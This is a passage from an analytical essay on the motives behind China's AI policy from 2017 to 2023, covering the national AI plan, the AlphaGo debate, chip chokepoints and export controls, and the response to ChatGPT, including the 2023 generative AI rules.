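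The 2017 plan also gave reasons for developing AI that had little to do with rivals. AI would provide a new source of growth while the economy needed difficult reforms. It would improve public services in an ageing country with serious environmental problems. It would help the state detect threats to social stability, partly by tracking changes in public mood.

The 2017 plan gives a mixed assessment of China's position. According to the plan, China was second in the world in AI papers and patents, led in speech and image recognition, and benefited from its data and huge demand for applications. But the plan also acknowledges a gap with developed countries. China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and it had far too few leading researchers. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* similarly describes Chinese leaders as "soberly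 aware" that the country might stay behind. The list of weaknesses is the closest the plan comes to strategic anxiety, though it reads more like an audit than like Wang Li's warning about falling under the control of others.

The plan has three stages, each with a goal for China's standing and two targets for the size of the industry.

| Year | Goal for China's standing | Core AI industry | Related industries |
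|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan | More than 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | More than 400 billion yuan | More than 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan | More than 10 trillion yuan |

Ding reads the industry figures as gross output, which includes sales to other industries as well as to final customers and so makes an industry look bigger than its contribution to GDP. One market research firm expected the core industry to produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. If that was right, the 2020 target required tenfold growth in three years, or about 115 per cent a year. The required rate then dropped to about 22 per cent a year until 2025 and about 20 per cent a year until 2030. The fastest growth was therefore due while China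 was only supposed to be catching up. DigiChina later suggested that the drafters might call their long-range targets educated guesses.

The plan then sets out six main tasks. The most detailed is research, which covers advances in basic theory, shared technical platforms, new AI degrees and more recruitment of leading scientists from abroad. The economic task covers uses of AI in manufacturing, farming, logistics, finance and commerce, and the social task covers uses in areas such as schools, hospitals, courts, transport and policing. The remaining tasks are military-civilian integration, infrastructure such as 5G networks and supercomputing centres, and the AI megaproject, which existing research programmes would support.

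The plan covers military-civilian integration in a single paragraph. It calls for research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry to set up regular channels of communication, and for technology to move in both directions between civilian and military users. It also calls for AI to support command and decision-making, wargaming and defence equipment, and encourages civilian researchers to join major defence projects. Foreign observers paid a lot of attention to these provisions. Creemers replied that modernising the armed forces was only one goal among many. That is a fair description of the text, though national defence also appears among the uses of AI in the goals for 2025 and 2030.

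### The "Sputnik moment"

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans feared they had fallen behind, and their government founded NASA and spent heavily on science education. The claim that AlphaGo had a similar effect on China comes mainly from Paul Mozur's New York Times article *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017), published when the plan came out. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told Mozur that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on the country's politicians. They described a "sort of Sputnik moment" that prepared the way for new funding. Mozur called AlphaGo one of the greatest impetuses for the plan.

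This is the best available testimony. The professors had taken part in the consultations, and their account fits the dates, since Lee Sedol lost almost sixteen months before the State Council completed the plan. But Mozur did not name them, and they were describing politicians' feelings rather than their own. As advisers on AI, they may also have had an interest in making the subject look urgent. It is unclear from the article whether the comparison with Sputnik was theirs or Mozur's.

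Much of the later coverage adds no new evidence. Quartz, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* and a press article that the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) reposted in August all relied on what the same two professors had told the Times. Ding also cites Mozur.

Kai-Fu Lee is a separate source, but mostly on how businesses reacted. *AI Superpowers* describes start-ups rushing to rebrand themselves as AI companies, and investors who supplied 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017. To people in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, AlphaGo was "both a challenge and an inspiration". That sounds more like excitement than fear, and Lee conceded that the buzz did not quite match the American reaction to Sputnik.

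Allen makes the argument most precisely. Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed them that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it, and Allen thought AlphaGo taught China the same two lessons about AI. Only the second lesson supports Zeng's claim. If a Chinese program had beaten Lee Sedol, Chinese officials would still have learned that AI was more powerful than they had supposed, and they would probably have spent more on it. The professors' account does not separate the two lessons, since a politician could have been deeply impressed by the match without feeling threatened by Google. The plan's list of weaknesses suggests that its drafters also had China's lag in mind, but they listed strengths alongside the weaknesses.

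### Whether China copied the American reports

Allen and Kania (2017), in *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that China had adopted the Obama administration's strategy while the Trump administration was abandoning it. The main American proposals were more long-term research funding, cooperation between government and technology companies, a supply of trained people, and measures against the risks of AI. Allen and Kania noted that the Chinese plan contained all of these, along with many of the details. They thought it understandable to conclude that the Chinese drafters had the White House reports at hand. *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, a New York Times article of February 2018, also found the documents remarkably similar.

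Setting the main provisions side by side gives a less clear result.

| Subject | White House reports, October 2016 | Chinese plan, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Give priority to long-term research that industry is unlikely to fund | Give long-term support to basic theory and launch an AI megaproject |
| People and machines | Find effective ways for people and AI to work together | Study "hybrid enhanced intelligence", which combines people and machines |
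| Data | Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing | Build public data libraries, standard test datasets and cloud platforms |
| Standards | Evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks | Establish initial technical standards by 2020 |
| Ethics and safety | Study ethical, legal and social effects, and make systems safe and secure | Establish initial laws, ethical norms and safety assessment by 2025 |
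| Talent | Study what the AI workforce needs | Create AI degrees, add graduate places and recruit scientists from abroad |
| Industry | No output target | Core industry above 1 trillion yuan by 2030 |
| Defence | Complete a single policy on autonomous weapons | Move AI between civilian and military users |

The rows on data match most closely, since both governments wanted public datasets and testing facilities. The other rows match more in subject than in the measures proposed. On talent, the Americans recommended a study, whereas the Chinese drafters wanted universities to open AI institutes and take more doctoral students. None of the 23 American recommendations or seven strategies resembles the Chinese plan's industry targets, which are probably its best-known feature. The two countries' defence provisions are nearly unrelated.

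It is also hard to imagine a national AI strategy that left out research, data, standards, ethics and talent. A comparison with Canada's strategy would help. Researchers from Tencent and an institute under China's industry ministry wrote in a 2017 book, which Ding translated in part, that China had followed both the United States and Canada in releasing a national strategy. If the Canadian strategy resembled the Chinese plan as closely as the White House reports do, the plan's similarity to those reports would be weak evidence that China copied from Washington.

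Sheehan's method of tracing a document's terms to their origin points to a domestic source for much of the research agenda. The drafters gave prominence to big data intelligence, cross-media intelligence, swarm intelligence, hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems. In an August 2017 brief by Creemers and colleagues, Kania identified these as "AI 2.0" technologies, and AI 2.0 was the name of the Chinese Academy of Engineering's programme. Hybrid intelligence has a counterpart in the American strategy on cooperation between people and AI. Swarm intelligence is not among the seven American strategies, nor is quantum computing, which also has a research programme in the Chinese plan.

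Allen and Kania did not quote anybody who helped write the plan. They were also writing for a Washington audience at a time when the administration proposed to cut the National Science Foundation's AI research by 10 per cent, and the comparison made the cut look foolish. Their claim could still be right, and a weaker version, that the drafters knew the American reports and took some ideas from them, is very likely true.

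Other evidence suggests that Chinese experts were watching American policy closely. Ding noticed that Baidu searches for AI jumped around the time of the first White House report. The Tencent book called the United States "undoubtedly the forerunner" in AI research, although it also covered the European Union, Japan and Britain. In February 2017 the government agreed to fund a deep-learning laboratory at Baidu, and Quartz thought the laboratory was clearly modelled on DeepMind. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to build a neural-network chip by 2021 with twenty times the performance and energy efficiency of the M40, a product of the American company Nvidia.

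All of this points to emulation more than to anxiety. The Tencent authors, for example, titled their section on China "from 'running after' to 'setting the pace'" and expected the country to go from follower to leader.

### Planning habits, ministries and the economy

The plan can also be explained by domestic politics. Creemers called it a legacy of central planning. Chinese leaders start from one fundamental tension in society, which in 2017 was between the nation's material needs and its low productivity. They then derive smaller problems from it, level by level, in a structure Creemers compared to a pyramid of champagne glasses. Science and technology have been a standard remedy since Deng Xiaoping led the country. On this view, AI was the latest stage of a programme that had already put government data and services online.

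Creemers's account fits the plan's dates well. The science plan of 2006 ended in 2020, which was also the government's deadline for a "moderately prosperous society". Made in China 2025 was named for its target year, and the new megaprojects were to run until 2030. The drafters seem to have taken their dates from existing government plans, so American influence is not needed to explain the choice of 2030.

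Planning habits may also explain part of the ambition. The robotics plan of April 2016 had already set a goal of putting China first in the world, so officials might have thought it strange to set a lower one for AI. But the AI goal is much wider, since it covers theory and technology as well as production. The drafters also wanted a "first-mover advantage", which suggests they thought someone else might move first.

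The "Internet Plus" AI plan of 2016 covered the years to 2018, but the State Council issued another AI plan in 2017, when the first had more than a year left. AlphaGo and the White House reports could explain the hurry, but so could rivalry between ministries. Triolo and Webster saw the science ministry's influence in the new plan and pointed out that it links AI to nearly every other notable science programme. The 2016 plan had assigned the work to four agencies, and Ding found that the new plan mentioned only one of them, the science ministry.

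Other agencies soon joined the science ministry in working on AI. Fifteen agencies had a part in the work when the ministry's new AI office opened a few months later, and in December 2017 the industry ministry issued its own three-year action plan. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) attributed some of this activity to Xi Jinping, whose interest in AI made the plan politically important for officials as well as economically important.

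Such quarrels had a precedent in the 2006 science plan. About 2,000 officials, researchers and managers helped draft it, and they fought over it openly. In 2004, prominent scientists criticised the draft in a special issue of *Nature*.

Rivalry between ministries and anxiety about foreign technology can easily reinforce each other. A ministry that wanted control of AI had a strong argument in AlphaGo's victory, which 280 million people had watched.

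Kania's account comes closest to Zeng's. Kania thought Chinese leaders saw innovation, especially in AI, as a core part of international competition, and she read the plan as a programme for indigenous innovation, meaning technology that China develops for itself. In her reading, Chinese companies would buy foreign firms and open laboratories abroad for now, but China would need these less as its own capacity grew. Worry about depending on foreigners is a form of strategic anxiety, and Creemers agreed that Beijing saw reliance on foreign technology as a security risk. But the worry is older than AlphaGo, since the 2006 science plan already contained a target for indigenous innovation.

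Ding considered economic benefit the main immediate motive for developing AI. The consultancies PwC and McKinsey expected China to gain more from AI than any other economy, and more Chinese AI companies had started up between 2014 and 2016 than in all earlier years combined. The plan's numerical targets support this view, since they all concern industry.

Ding also tried to measure how far China was behind the United States. His index combines each country's share of the world total in hardware, data, research and commercial activity into a score out of 100. The United States scored 33 and China 17, with China ahead only in data. Data would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other areas for the two countries to score the same. Ding called the index a first estimate, but Chinese planners who thought their country was behind were probably right. A gap of that size would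 interest even an economic planner who wasn't thinking about American weapons.

China would almost certainly still have had a national AI policy without AlphaGo or the White House reports, because it already had one. It would probably have launched an AI megaproject eventually. Ding describes a similar path for biotechnology, which grew from a modest programme in the 1980s to a field with a coordinating body, thirty national laboratories and substantial funding. The 2017 plan's research agenda, calendar and industry targets all have plausible domestic origins.

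The plan's speed is harder to explain. AI was not given a megaproject in July 2016, yet a year later it had its own State Council plan, which was fast for a government that had only just set its priorities until 2030. The most likely foreign cause is AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, since it is the one the two advisers named. The most likely domestic causes are the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the science ministry. The White House reports probably affected the plan's contents more than its timing.

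Ding thought it reasonable to suppose that American strategy had partly inspired the plan, but also warned about "mirror-imaging", people's assumption that others interpret events as they would. The same objection could be made to the Sputnik comparison, which projects the American reaction to a satellite in 1957 onto Beijing sixty years later.

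## Sanctions, self-reliance and growing confidence, 2018 to 2022

The 2017 plan listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses, alongside its shortage of leading researchers. Nine months later, in April 2018, the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling parts, software or technology to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years, on the grounds that ZTE had broken American sanctions on Iran. The ban made the weakness in chips much more urgent, because Chinese strategists who already worried that the United States was ahead now also had to worry that it could cut China off from American technology.

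### The ban on ZTE

ZTE's chairman, Yin Yimin, warned that the ban could immediately put the company into "shock" and harm its 80,000 employees, according to China Youth Daily (2018). The newspaper also reported that China spent about $260 billion on imported chips in 2017, more than it spent on imported oil, and exported only $67 billion worth.

The ban lasted 88 days. Caixin's *The Wake-Up Call for China's Chip Industry* (2018) identified manufacturing as the biggest weakness. Intel, TSMC and Samsung were already developing a 7-nanometre process (a smaller number means faster, more efficient chips), while China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had only just mastered 28 nanometres. An engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the magazine that China was catching up in ordinary processors but had not begun to close the gap in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use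 to train most AI models.

The computer scientist Li Guojie (2018), a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, drew lessons from the affair in a journal editorial. Li wrote that Chinese planners had mainly looked to foreign countries when they drew up science programmes, and that they should now pay more attention to supply chain security and find out which materials, parts, equipment and software foreign companies controlled. This advice moved away from emulation, because it required planners to consider what the Americans could withhold as well as what they were working on.

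But Li thought it neither possible nor necessary to replace every imported chip, and he criticised people who expected quick results. He argued that Chinese chip and software makers needed customers more than research grants, because complex products improve only through use, so government bodies and state companies should buy their products. Fear of being cut off could also be an argument for moving talent out of AI. Li complained that too many computer scientists were going into AI and pattern recognition, where it was easier to publish papers and win honours, while basic hardware and software lagged.

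### The list of 35 chokepoints

A chokepoint technology is a foreign product or technique that China needs and another state could withhold. The Chinese phrase, 卡脖子, means to grip someone by the neck. From April to July 2018, the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* published 35 articles, each on one such technology. CSET researchers who analysed the series found it unusual because official documents seldom name the technologies China lacks or their foreign suppliers.

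China's worst dependencies were in high-end electronic components and special steel alloys, where one or a few companies in the United States or other democracies dominated the market. But the articles put much of the blame on two problems in China's own economy that American policy had not caused. Chinese companies often bought foreign parts because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and breakthroughs at Chinese universities often found no commercial use.

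The United States was not the main supplier of many items on the list. In a *Global Times* column written five years later, Chen Jing counted about 20 of the 35 as stand-alone products, such as tactile sensors, heavy gas turbines and battery separators. These were mostly controlled by companies in countries such as Japan, Germany and Sweden. Chen wanted to show that American sanctions were failing and claimed Chinese breakthroughs in most of these products, but admitted that chips remained the hardest problem. Even if the breakthroughs were exaggerated, Chen's count makes the list weaker evidence of anxiety about America in particular.

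China's worry about depending on foreign technology predated 2018. In its 2016 innovation strategy, the government had already complained that others controlled key technologies. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025) traces the pursuit of self-reliance in chips to a 1986 plan, which the government revived starting in 2014. China would have supported its chip industry even without the ZTE ban, so the ban can explain only why that support became more urgent.

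### What leaders heard in 2018

Tan lectured China's legislators a few months after the ban. He said the gap with the world leader was "not small" and listed weaknesses in basic research, original results, top talent, chips, open-source software, technical standards and AI law. Several of his figures compared China directly with the United States.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
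| AI companies, 2018 | 2,039 | 1,040 |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, early 2017 | More than 850,000 | Just over 50,000 |
| High-quality papers on frontier AI topics | 1,325 | 248 |
| Authors of papers on those topics | 4,804 | 2,267 |

China published more AI papers than any other country but ranked 34th in how often other researchers cited them, adjusted for field. No Chinese company made the top ten in one firm's ranking of AI chipmakers. Some of these numbers are rough. LinkedIn, for example, counts only its own members and presumably missed many Chinese engineers. Tan also cited a 2018 University of Oxford report that put China's AI capabilities at about half those of the United States. That figure almost certainly came from Ding's rough index.

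Tan concluded from the ZTE case that China had to develop its own core technologies "to avoid repeating this disaster". He wanted it to start developing the chips, software platforms and theory that AI would need before it became dependent on foreigners for those too. He admired the cooperation between the American armed forces, companies and universities, and wanted China to build something similar.

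But this was one of eight recommendations, and the first was to be realistic. Tan said that the public had wrongly believed AI was omnipotent after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and that local governments and investors had then rushed into the industry. He warned of a bubble, with parts of the industry growing too fast. Although he said China was behind, he thought its market, data and government support gave it a good chance of becoming the world's frontrunner.

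The Politburo held its study session on AI on 31 October 2018, with a lecture by Gao Wen of Peking University. According to the official account, Xi Jinping himself used the language of chokepoints, saying that China must keep the core technologies of AI firmly in its own hands. The account summarises Xi's speech but not Gao's lecture, so Tan's text is better evidence of what experts were telling the leadership that autumn.

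### Huawei and the expert consortium

In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the telecoms company Huawei, in Vancouver. *Chokepoint Consortium* (Laha, 2023) describes how Chinese leaders then realised that Huawei might soon struggle to buy American technology. On 24 April 2019 the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited applications for an emergency grant to study the chokepoint problem. Less than a month later, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence.

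The Asymmetric, a newsletter, describes the emergency project and the list of 35 technologies as reactions to American cut-offs. This is plausible for ZTE, but the Huawei listing can't have prompted them because it came after both the articles and the call for applications. The foundation was able to react quickly. In 2017, it called for research on the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement 22 days after President Trump announced it.

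Six lead scholars won the chokepoint grant and managed dozens of researchers for a year. The main project received 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) and the five smaller ones apparently 160,000 yuan each, for a total of about a million yuan. The government was paying for advice, since that is too little money to develop a chip.

Chen Jin, a Tsinghua University professor who led the main project, concluded that China's way of organising research could not solve the problem. Chen found that ministries coordinated poorly, and proposed a higher-level body to direct science and technology and an early-warning system for new chokepoints. In early 2023 the party created a Central Commission for Science and Technology, similar to the body Chen had proposed.

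Zhang Zhihe, of Shaanxi Normal University, studied chips in close contact with the memory-chip maker YMTC and other companies in Hubei province. He found that leading foreign chipmakers reinvested their profits in research, which YMTC could not yet afford to do. He recommended more training, more basic research and closer work between universities and companies, most of which would benefit YMTC. In a later paper, Zhang and his co-authors compared China with Japan, which had given in to American trade pressure and then stagnated. They argued that self-reliance was allowing China to resist that pressure.

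According to a summary on his university's website, eight senior officials assessed Zhang's reports, and a confidential one went to Liu He, the vice premier in charge of the economy. This is unusually good evidence that experts' worries reached the leadership, though a university has reason to advertise its influence. It is less clear that the reports changed anything. Laha thought officials were probably already considering many of the consortium's ideas. The education ministry had announced new research platforms before the grant existed, and the reform of China's engineering research centres was under way before Zhang published his advice on them.

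American export controls forced Huawei to delay a new phone and sell its Honor brand. In September 2020 Xi told a meeting of scientists that China relied on imports for some critical devices, components and raw materials. That month Vice Premier Liu He visited a physics research institute, and Vice Premier Han Zheng visited Huawei and YMTC in Wuhan, according to an article on the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2020). The article also quoted Bai Chunli, president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as saying that China would turn the American chokepoint list into a list of research tasks.

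Bai's remark is some of the clearest evidence from this period that Washington's decisions about what to withhold helped determine the content of Chinese research plans, and so what Chinese scientists worked on. Money followed, and some of it was spent unwisely. Chinese entrepreneurs founded more than 4,350 semiconductor companies in the first two months of 2021, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, emphasized photonic chips, which use light to process data and might reduce China's dependence on foreign semiconductors.

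### Security as a way to win support

The strategists' fears may have influenced policy, but the government may also have made use of such fears. In international relations, to securitize an issue is to present it as a security threat, usually so that people will accept measures or sacrifices they might otherwise resist. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argued that China's central government was doing this with AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public.

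According to this argument, a provincial leader or an entrepreneur may have little interest in a national AI plan, or may want only its subsidies. But if Beijing describes AI as necessary for the nation's safety, joining in becomes a patriotic duty and holding back looks suspect. The message is persuasive because it draws on older anxieties, including memories of the "century of humiliation", when foreign powers with better technology defeated China. Competition with the United States and the party's concern for its own hold on power make it more persuasive.

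Zeng thought the strategy could backfire, because talk of security might make Chinese AI inward-looking and nationalistic and so damage the industry it was supposed to help. Zeng developed the argument in a 2022 book, *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*. In a review of the book, Creemers summarised a further drawback of the strategy: the United States and its allies had come to treat their relations with China as a security matter, and the resulting restrictions discouraged investors, entrepreneurs and talented people from joining Chinese AI projects.

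If Zeng is right, official policy produced some of the alarm in Chinese writing, and researchers should be careful about treating that alarm as a cause of policy. An engineer who writes that China must catch up or fall under foreign control may be repeating what the government wants engineers to believe. This complicates Zeng's own 2025 article, which argues that strategists' anxiety sped up the government's plans. Anxiety can be both a product and a cause of policy, since officials can only exploit a fear that people are ready to feel, and may well share it.

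The confidential report to Liu He on China's chip industry suggests that the government's worry about chips was real, since a government merely putting on a show of worry for the public would not have needed a secret report. For these years, there is no equally good evidence that officials were privately alarmed about AI itself.

### Confidence in Beijing from 2020

Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that from about 2020 many in the Communist Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI, and perhaps overtaken it. The Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for face recognition. China published more AI research than any other country, and Alibaba and Baidu had designed their own AI chips.

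The government meanwhile tightened its control of technology companies. It halted the payments company Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in New York. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, then wrote rules for AI. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and required companies to promote "positive energy". Its rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023.

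A government that feared it was losing a race in AI would probably not have treated its largest AI companies this way. Singer and Sheehan, who see Chinese policy as swinging between growth and control, take the crackdown as a sign of confidence, but they support this mainly with the companies' achievements rather than statements by officials. The crackdown also had other causes, so an official could have supported the fine on Alibaba without any opinion about American AI. Xi was campaigning against inequality, the party wanted firm political control for its hundredth anniversary in 2021, and the economy grew by 8.4 per cent that year, which made losses in one industry easier to accept.

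Still, leaders worried most publicly about chokepoints in some of the same years that they were most relaxed about AI. Xi's warning to the scientists came less than two months before the suspension of Ant's listing. The two attitudes were compatible because, as Tan had told the legislators in 2018, China was strong in applications such as face recognition but weak in the chips and software they depended on. His citation ranking also suggests that the number of Chinese papers was a poor reason for confidence.

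This is a problem for any account that explains Chinese AI policy by one steady anxiety. Between 2020 and 2022, the anxiety was mostly about supplies.

### The Peking University study

On 30 January 2022, Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies posted a comparison of Chinese and American strength in information technology, AI and aerospace. Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese expert on the United States, had overseen the document, which was gone within a week. *A Beijing think tank offered a frank review of China's technological weaknesses* (Normile, 2022) described it as eight pages long, without supporting data, and condensed from the interim report of a larger study.

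The researchers judged that China was behind the United States in most fields, level in a few and ahead in very few. In AI, China was strong in face recognition, speech recognition and computer vision, while the United States led in chips and algorithms. The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?* highlighted the finding that 88 per cent of the Chinese who went to the United States to study AI found work there and only 10 per cent returned to China, which must have been unwelcome in Beijing.

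The most quoted conclusion was that decoupling, the breaking of technological ties between the two countries, would hurt both, but that China's losses "may be greater at present". The researchers expected Washington to keep ties only in low-tech or low-value-added industries. They advised China to continue academic exchanges, spend more on research and keep its skilled people at home.

Other Chinese scholars had similar worries. In January 2022, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences listed targeted decoupling of supply chains among the ten main global risks to China that year, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. *Mind the Gap*, a survey of Chinese academic articles on decoupling, found that scholars often recommended both staying open to the world and becoming more self-reliant.

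No one has publicly explained the withdrawal. A notice on WeChat said the author had deleted the study, and the institute did not answer reporters' questions. Asia Times dated the removal to two days after media in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States began reporting on the study, so embarrassment abroad may have been the reason. Denis Simon, a specialist in Chinese science policy, told Normile that the reasons were probably political, since a report from such a university should not be admitting China's vulnerability.

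*The Coming Technology Picture* (Wang, 2023), an English essay published a year later, covered the same three fields and repeated almost exactly the verdict that China followed in most areas and led in very few. This makes it less likely that the whole subject was censored. The essay described decoupling as apparently unstoppable but left out the judgement that China would lose more. That judgement may have caused the trouble in 2022. Alternatively, the authorities may have cared less about an essay in English.

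Either way, the episode complicates Zeng's argument about securitization. If officials had wanted as much alarm as possible, the study would have been useful to them. They evidently did not object to hearing about chokepoints, since a state newspaper had published 35 of them. But the usual message was that foreigners were trying to hold China back and that China would overcome this by its own efforts. A prediction that China would come off worse undermines the claim that it would succeed.

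### The export controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the advanced GPUs needed to train large AI models. Earlier measures had hit particular companies, but these controls threatened Chinese AI as a whole, and at the time they looked like a major and perhaps existential danger. Singer and Sheehan judge that their effect turned out to be modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

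In a paper CSIS translated as *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, two Chinese economists described an American shift from broad decoupling to a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies that matter for national security. They also saw Washington combine controls with subsidies, as in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The act offered the semiconductor industry $52.7 billion and barred recipients for ten years from major deals that might strengthen Chinese chipmaking.

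The economists doubted that the policy would work well, because American allies disagreed about how far and how fast to go, American companies wanted to keep selling to China, and the two American parties quarrelled over China policy. They recommended that China improve relations with those allies, trade more with developing countries, keep talking to Washington and invest in its own science. Only the last of these is a technology policy. The economists clearly considered the United States hostile, but they thought China had time to respond through diplomacy and trade.

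The state put $7 billion into YMTC in early 2023, and the party created its new science commission at about the same time. Both actions are consistent with a reaction to the October controls, but YMTC had depended on state money for years, and Chen Jin had proposed a higher-level body in 2020. The timing is even harder to interpret for AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls, and the Chinese government had to respond to both at once.

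## The reaction to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT was a language model, while the Chinese successes that had made Beijing confident about AI were mostly in other fields, such as face recognition. Chinese commentators asked how their country had missed this kind of AI. In April 2023 China's internet regulator drafted strict rules for such systems, and by July the government had softened them. Scholars disagree about whether fear of the American lead or trouble in the Chinese economy prompted the change.

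### Why China had missed it

The most widely shared answer was an anonymous social media post, which Jiang and Feng described in *ChatGPT sparks investment frenzy and soul searching in China’s artificial intelligence drive*. It addressed the reader as a parent who had sent a smart child out to earn quick money instead of paying for his studies. When the child next door publishes a revolutionary doctoral paper, it said, "don't ask why that kid is so smart". The child sent out to work stood for China's technology companies, which the author thought too short-sighted to pay for long-term research. The post is self-criticism of the kind Zeng found among military authors, though it sounds more envious than frightened.

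OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 set off a burst of announcements from Chinese developers of language models. But according to The Diplomat's *China Isn't Losing Sleep Over ChatGPT*, this work largely died down in 2022, just as it was speeding up in the United States, and many of the Chinese models from 2021 had never been validated. After ChatGPT, Chinese companies rushed to build similar products. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023. The rush left the companies open to the criticism that they were better at imitating American products than at inventing their own.

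Commentators also blamed a shortage of computing power. The export controls of October 2022 could make it harder for China to catch up, but they came too late to explain why OpenAI built ChatGPT first.

Censorship is a better explanation, partly because it limits the text that developers can use. *Generative AI and the future for China's diplomacy* (Manfredi-Sánchez and Morales, 2024) notes that Chinese developers could not use Reddit or Wikipedia and had to train their models in everyday language on local forums such as Zhihu, which the authorities supervise. People who cannot post anonymously also tend to write in more standardised language. Many companies avoided open conversation and built AI for search, electric vehicles and other businesses, where users seldom ask about politics.

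Investors were cautious too, because they did not want to offend the government and damage their other businesses. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, added that the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had discouraged investment in consumer technology. If so, the companies' short-sightedness was partly a sensible response to government policy. It is much safer for an author in China to say that companies are greedy than that the government frightened them, which may have helped the story of the two children spread.

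### Huang and Yao on haves and have-nots

Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism, and Yao Haolong, a master's student in international relations, gave one of the gloomiest Chinese assessments. They argued in a Chinese journal of international security studies that generative AI would strengthen American power and leave most other countries further behind. *A Reshaped World?* is CSIS's translation of their article.

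They argue that an early lead in large models tends to grow because building one takes years of investment and a great deal of infrastructure. The leader can use its advantage in algorithms or computing power to advance other technologies. Researchers elsewhere follow its methods, which lets it set the rules for everyone. They conclude that latecomers, especially those that cannot import chips, will struggle to "overtake on the curve" in a "winner takes all" contest.

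Huang and Yao then applied this to the world economy. Developing countries compete mainly through cheap labour and natural resources, and AI reduces the demand for labour. They fall further behind whether they depend on the leading countries for technology or keep accepting the older industries that rich countries move abroad.

The article also describes political dangers. In its account, Washington treats leadership in AI as a way to preserve American hegemony. A government with the best models could flood other countries with propaganda tailored to each group using what people had told their chatbots. It could also piece together another state's secrets from scattered data such as port shipments. Technologically weak countries would be "unilaterally transparent" to strong ones.

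This is a better argument for a permanent lag than Hu Xiaofeng's in 2016, because it explains why a lead in AI might grow by itself. But Huang and Yao's own history of ChatGPT counts against it. They traced ChatGPT to the transformer, a model design that Google researchers proposed in 2017 and OpenAI then used. Google did not get all the gains from the design, so a follower can evidently benefit from a leader's research.

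Huang and Yao were more hopeful in their remedies than in their diagnosis. They wanted a national AI committee to end the confusion of having many agencies govern AI, more money for basic research, shared data and computing, and better offers to Chinese scientists abroad. They put China's shortage of people trained in large models at nearly 30 million, an implausible number for a research specialty. They also wanted China to share models and data with developing countries, partly to break what they called the American "Technological Democratic Alliance". This advice makes sense only if China already has advanced AI or is close to having it.

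*Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, observed that such pessimism had become more common since the United States began to restrict chip exports. It also discussed three other Chinese texts from the same period: a white paper from a research institute under the industry ministry; remarks by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology; and the official summary of a State Council meeting on rural development. These were mainly about what AI could do for the economy and how to manage its risks. Only Huang and Yao made rivalry with the United States their main subject. In this small sample of four, the texts from people closest to power focused least on the United States.

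### The draft and final rules of 2023

The government first tried to keep ChatGPT away from Chinese users. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but sellers on the shopping site Taobao soon offered ChatGPT logins. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to give their users access to ChatGPT.

On 11 April 2023 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI. One of them required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and objective, which is practically impossible when a model learns from much of the internet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* recorded concerns that the draft would slow Chinese technology companies.

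Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while Baidu quietly lobbied for similar ones. Singer and Sheehan call the pushback unprecedented and quote the title of an analysis by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Sun and Zeng write in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Megvii were among the companies whose views seem to have influenced the revision.

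The final rules, dated 10 July, took effect on 15 August. The table compares the translations in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Research, development, and use" of generative AI products, as well as public services | Services to the public only |
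| Training data | Companies must "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Companies must "employ effective measures to increase the quality of training data" |
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Companies must take steps "to increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content" |
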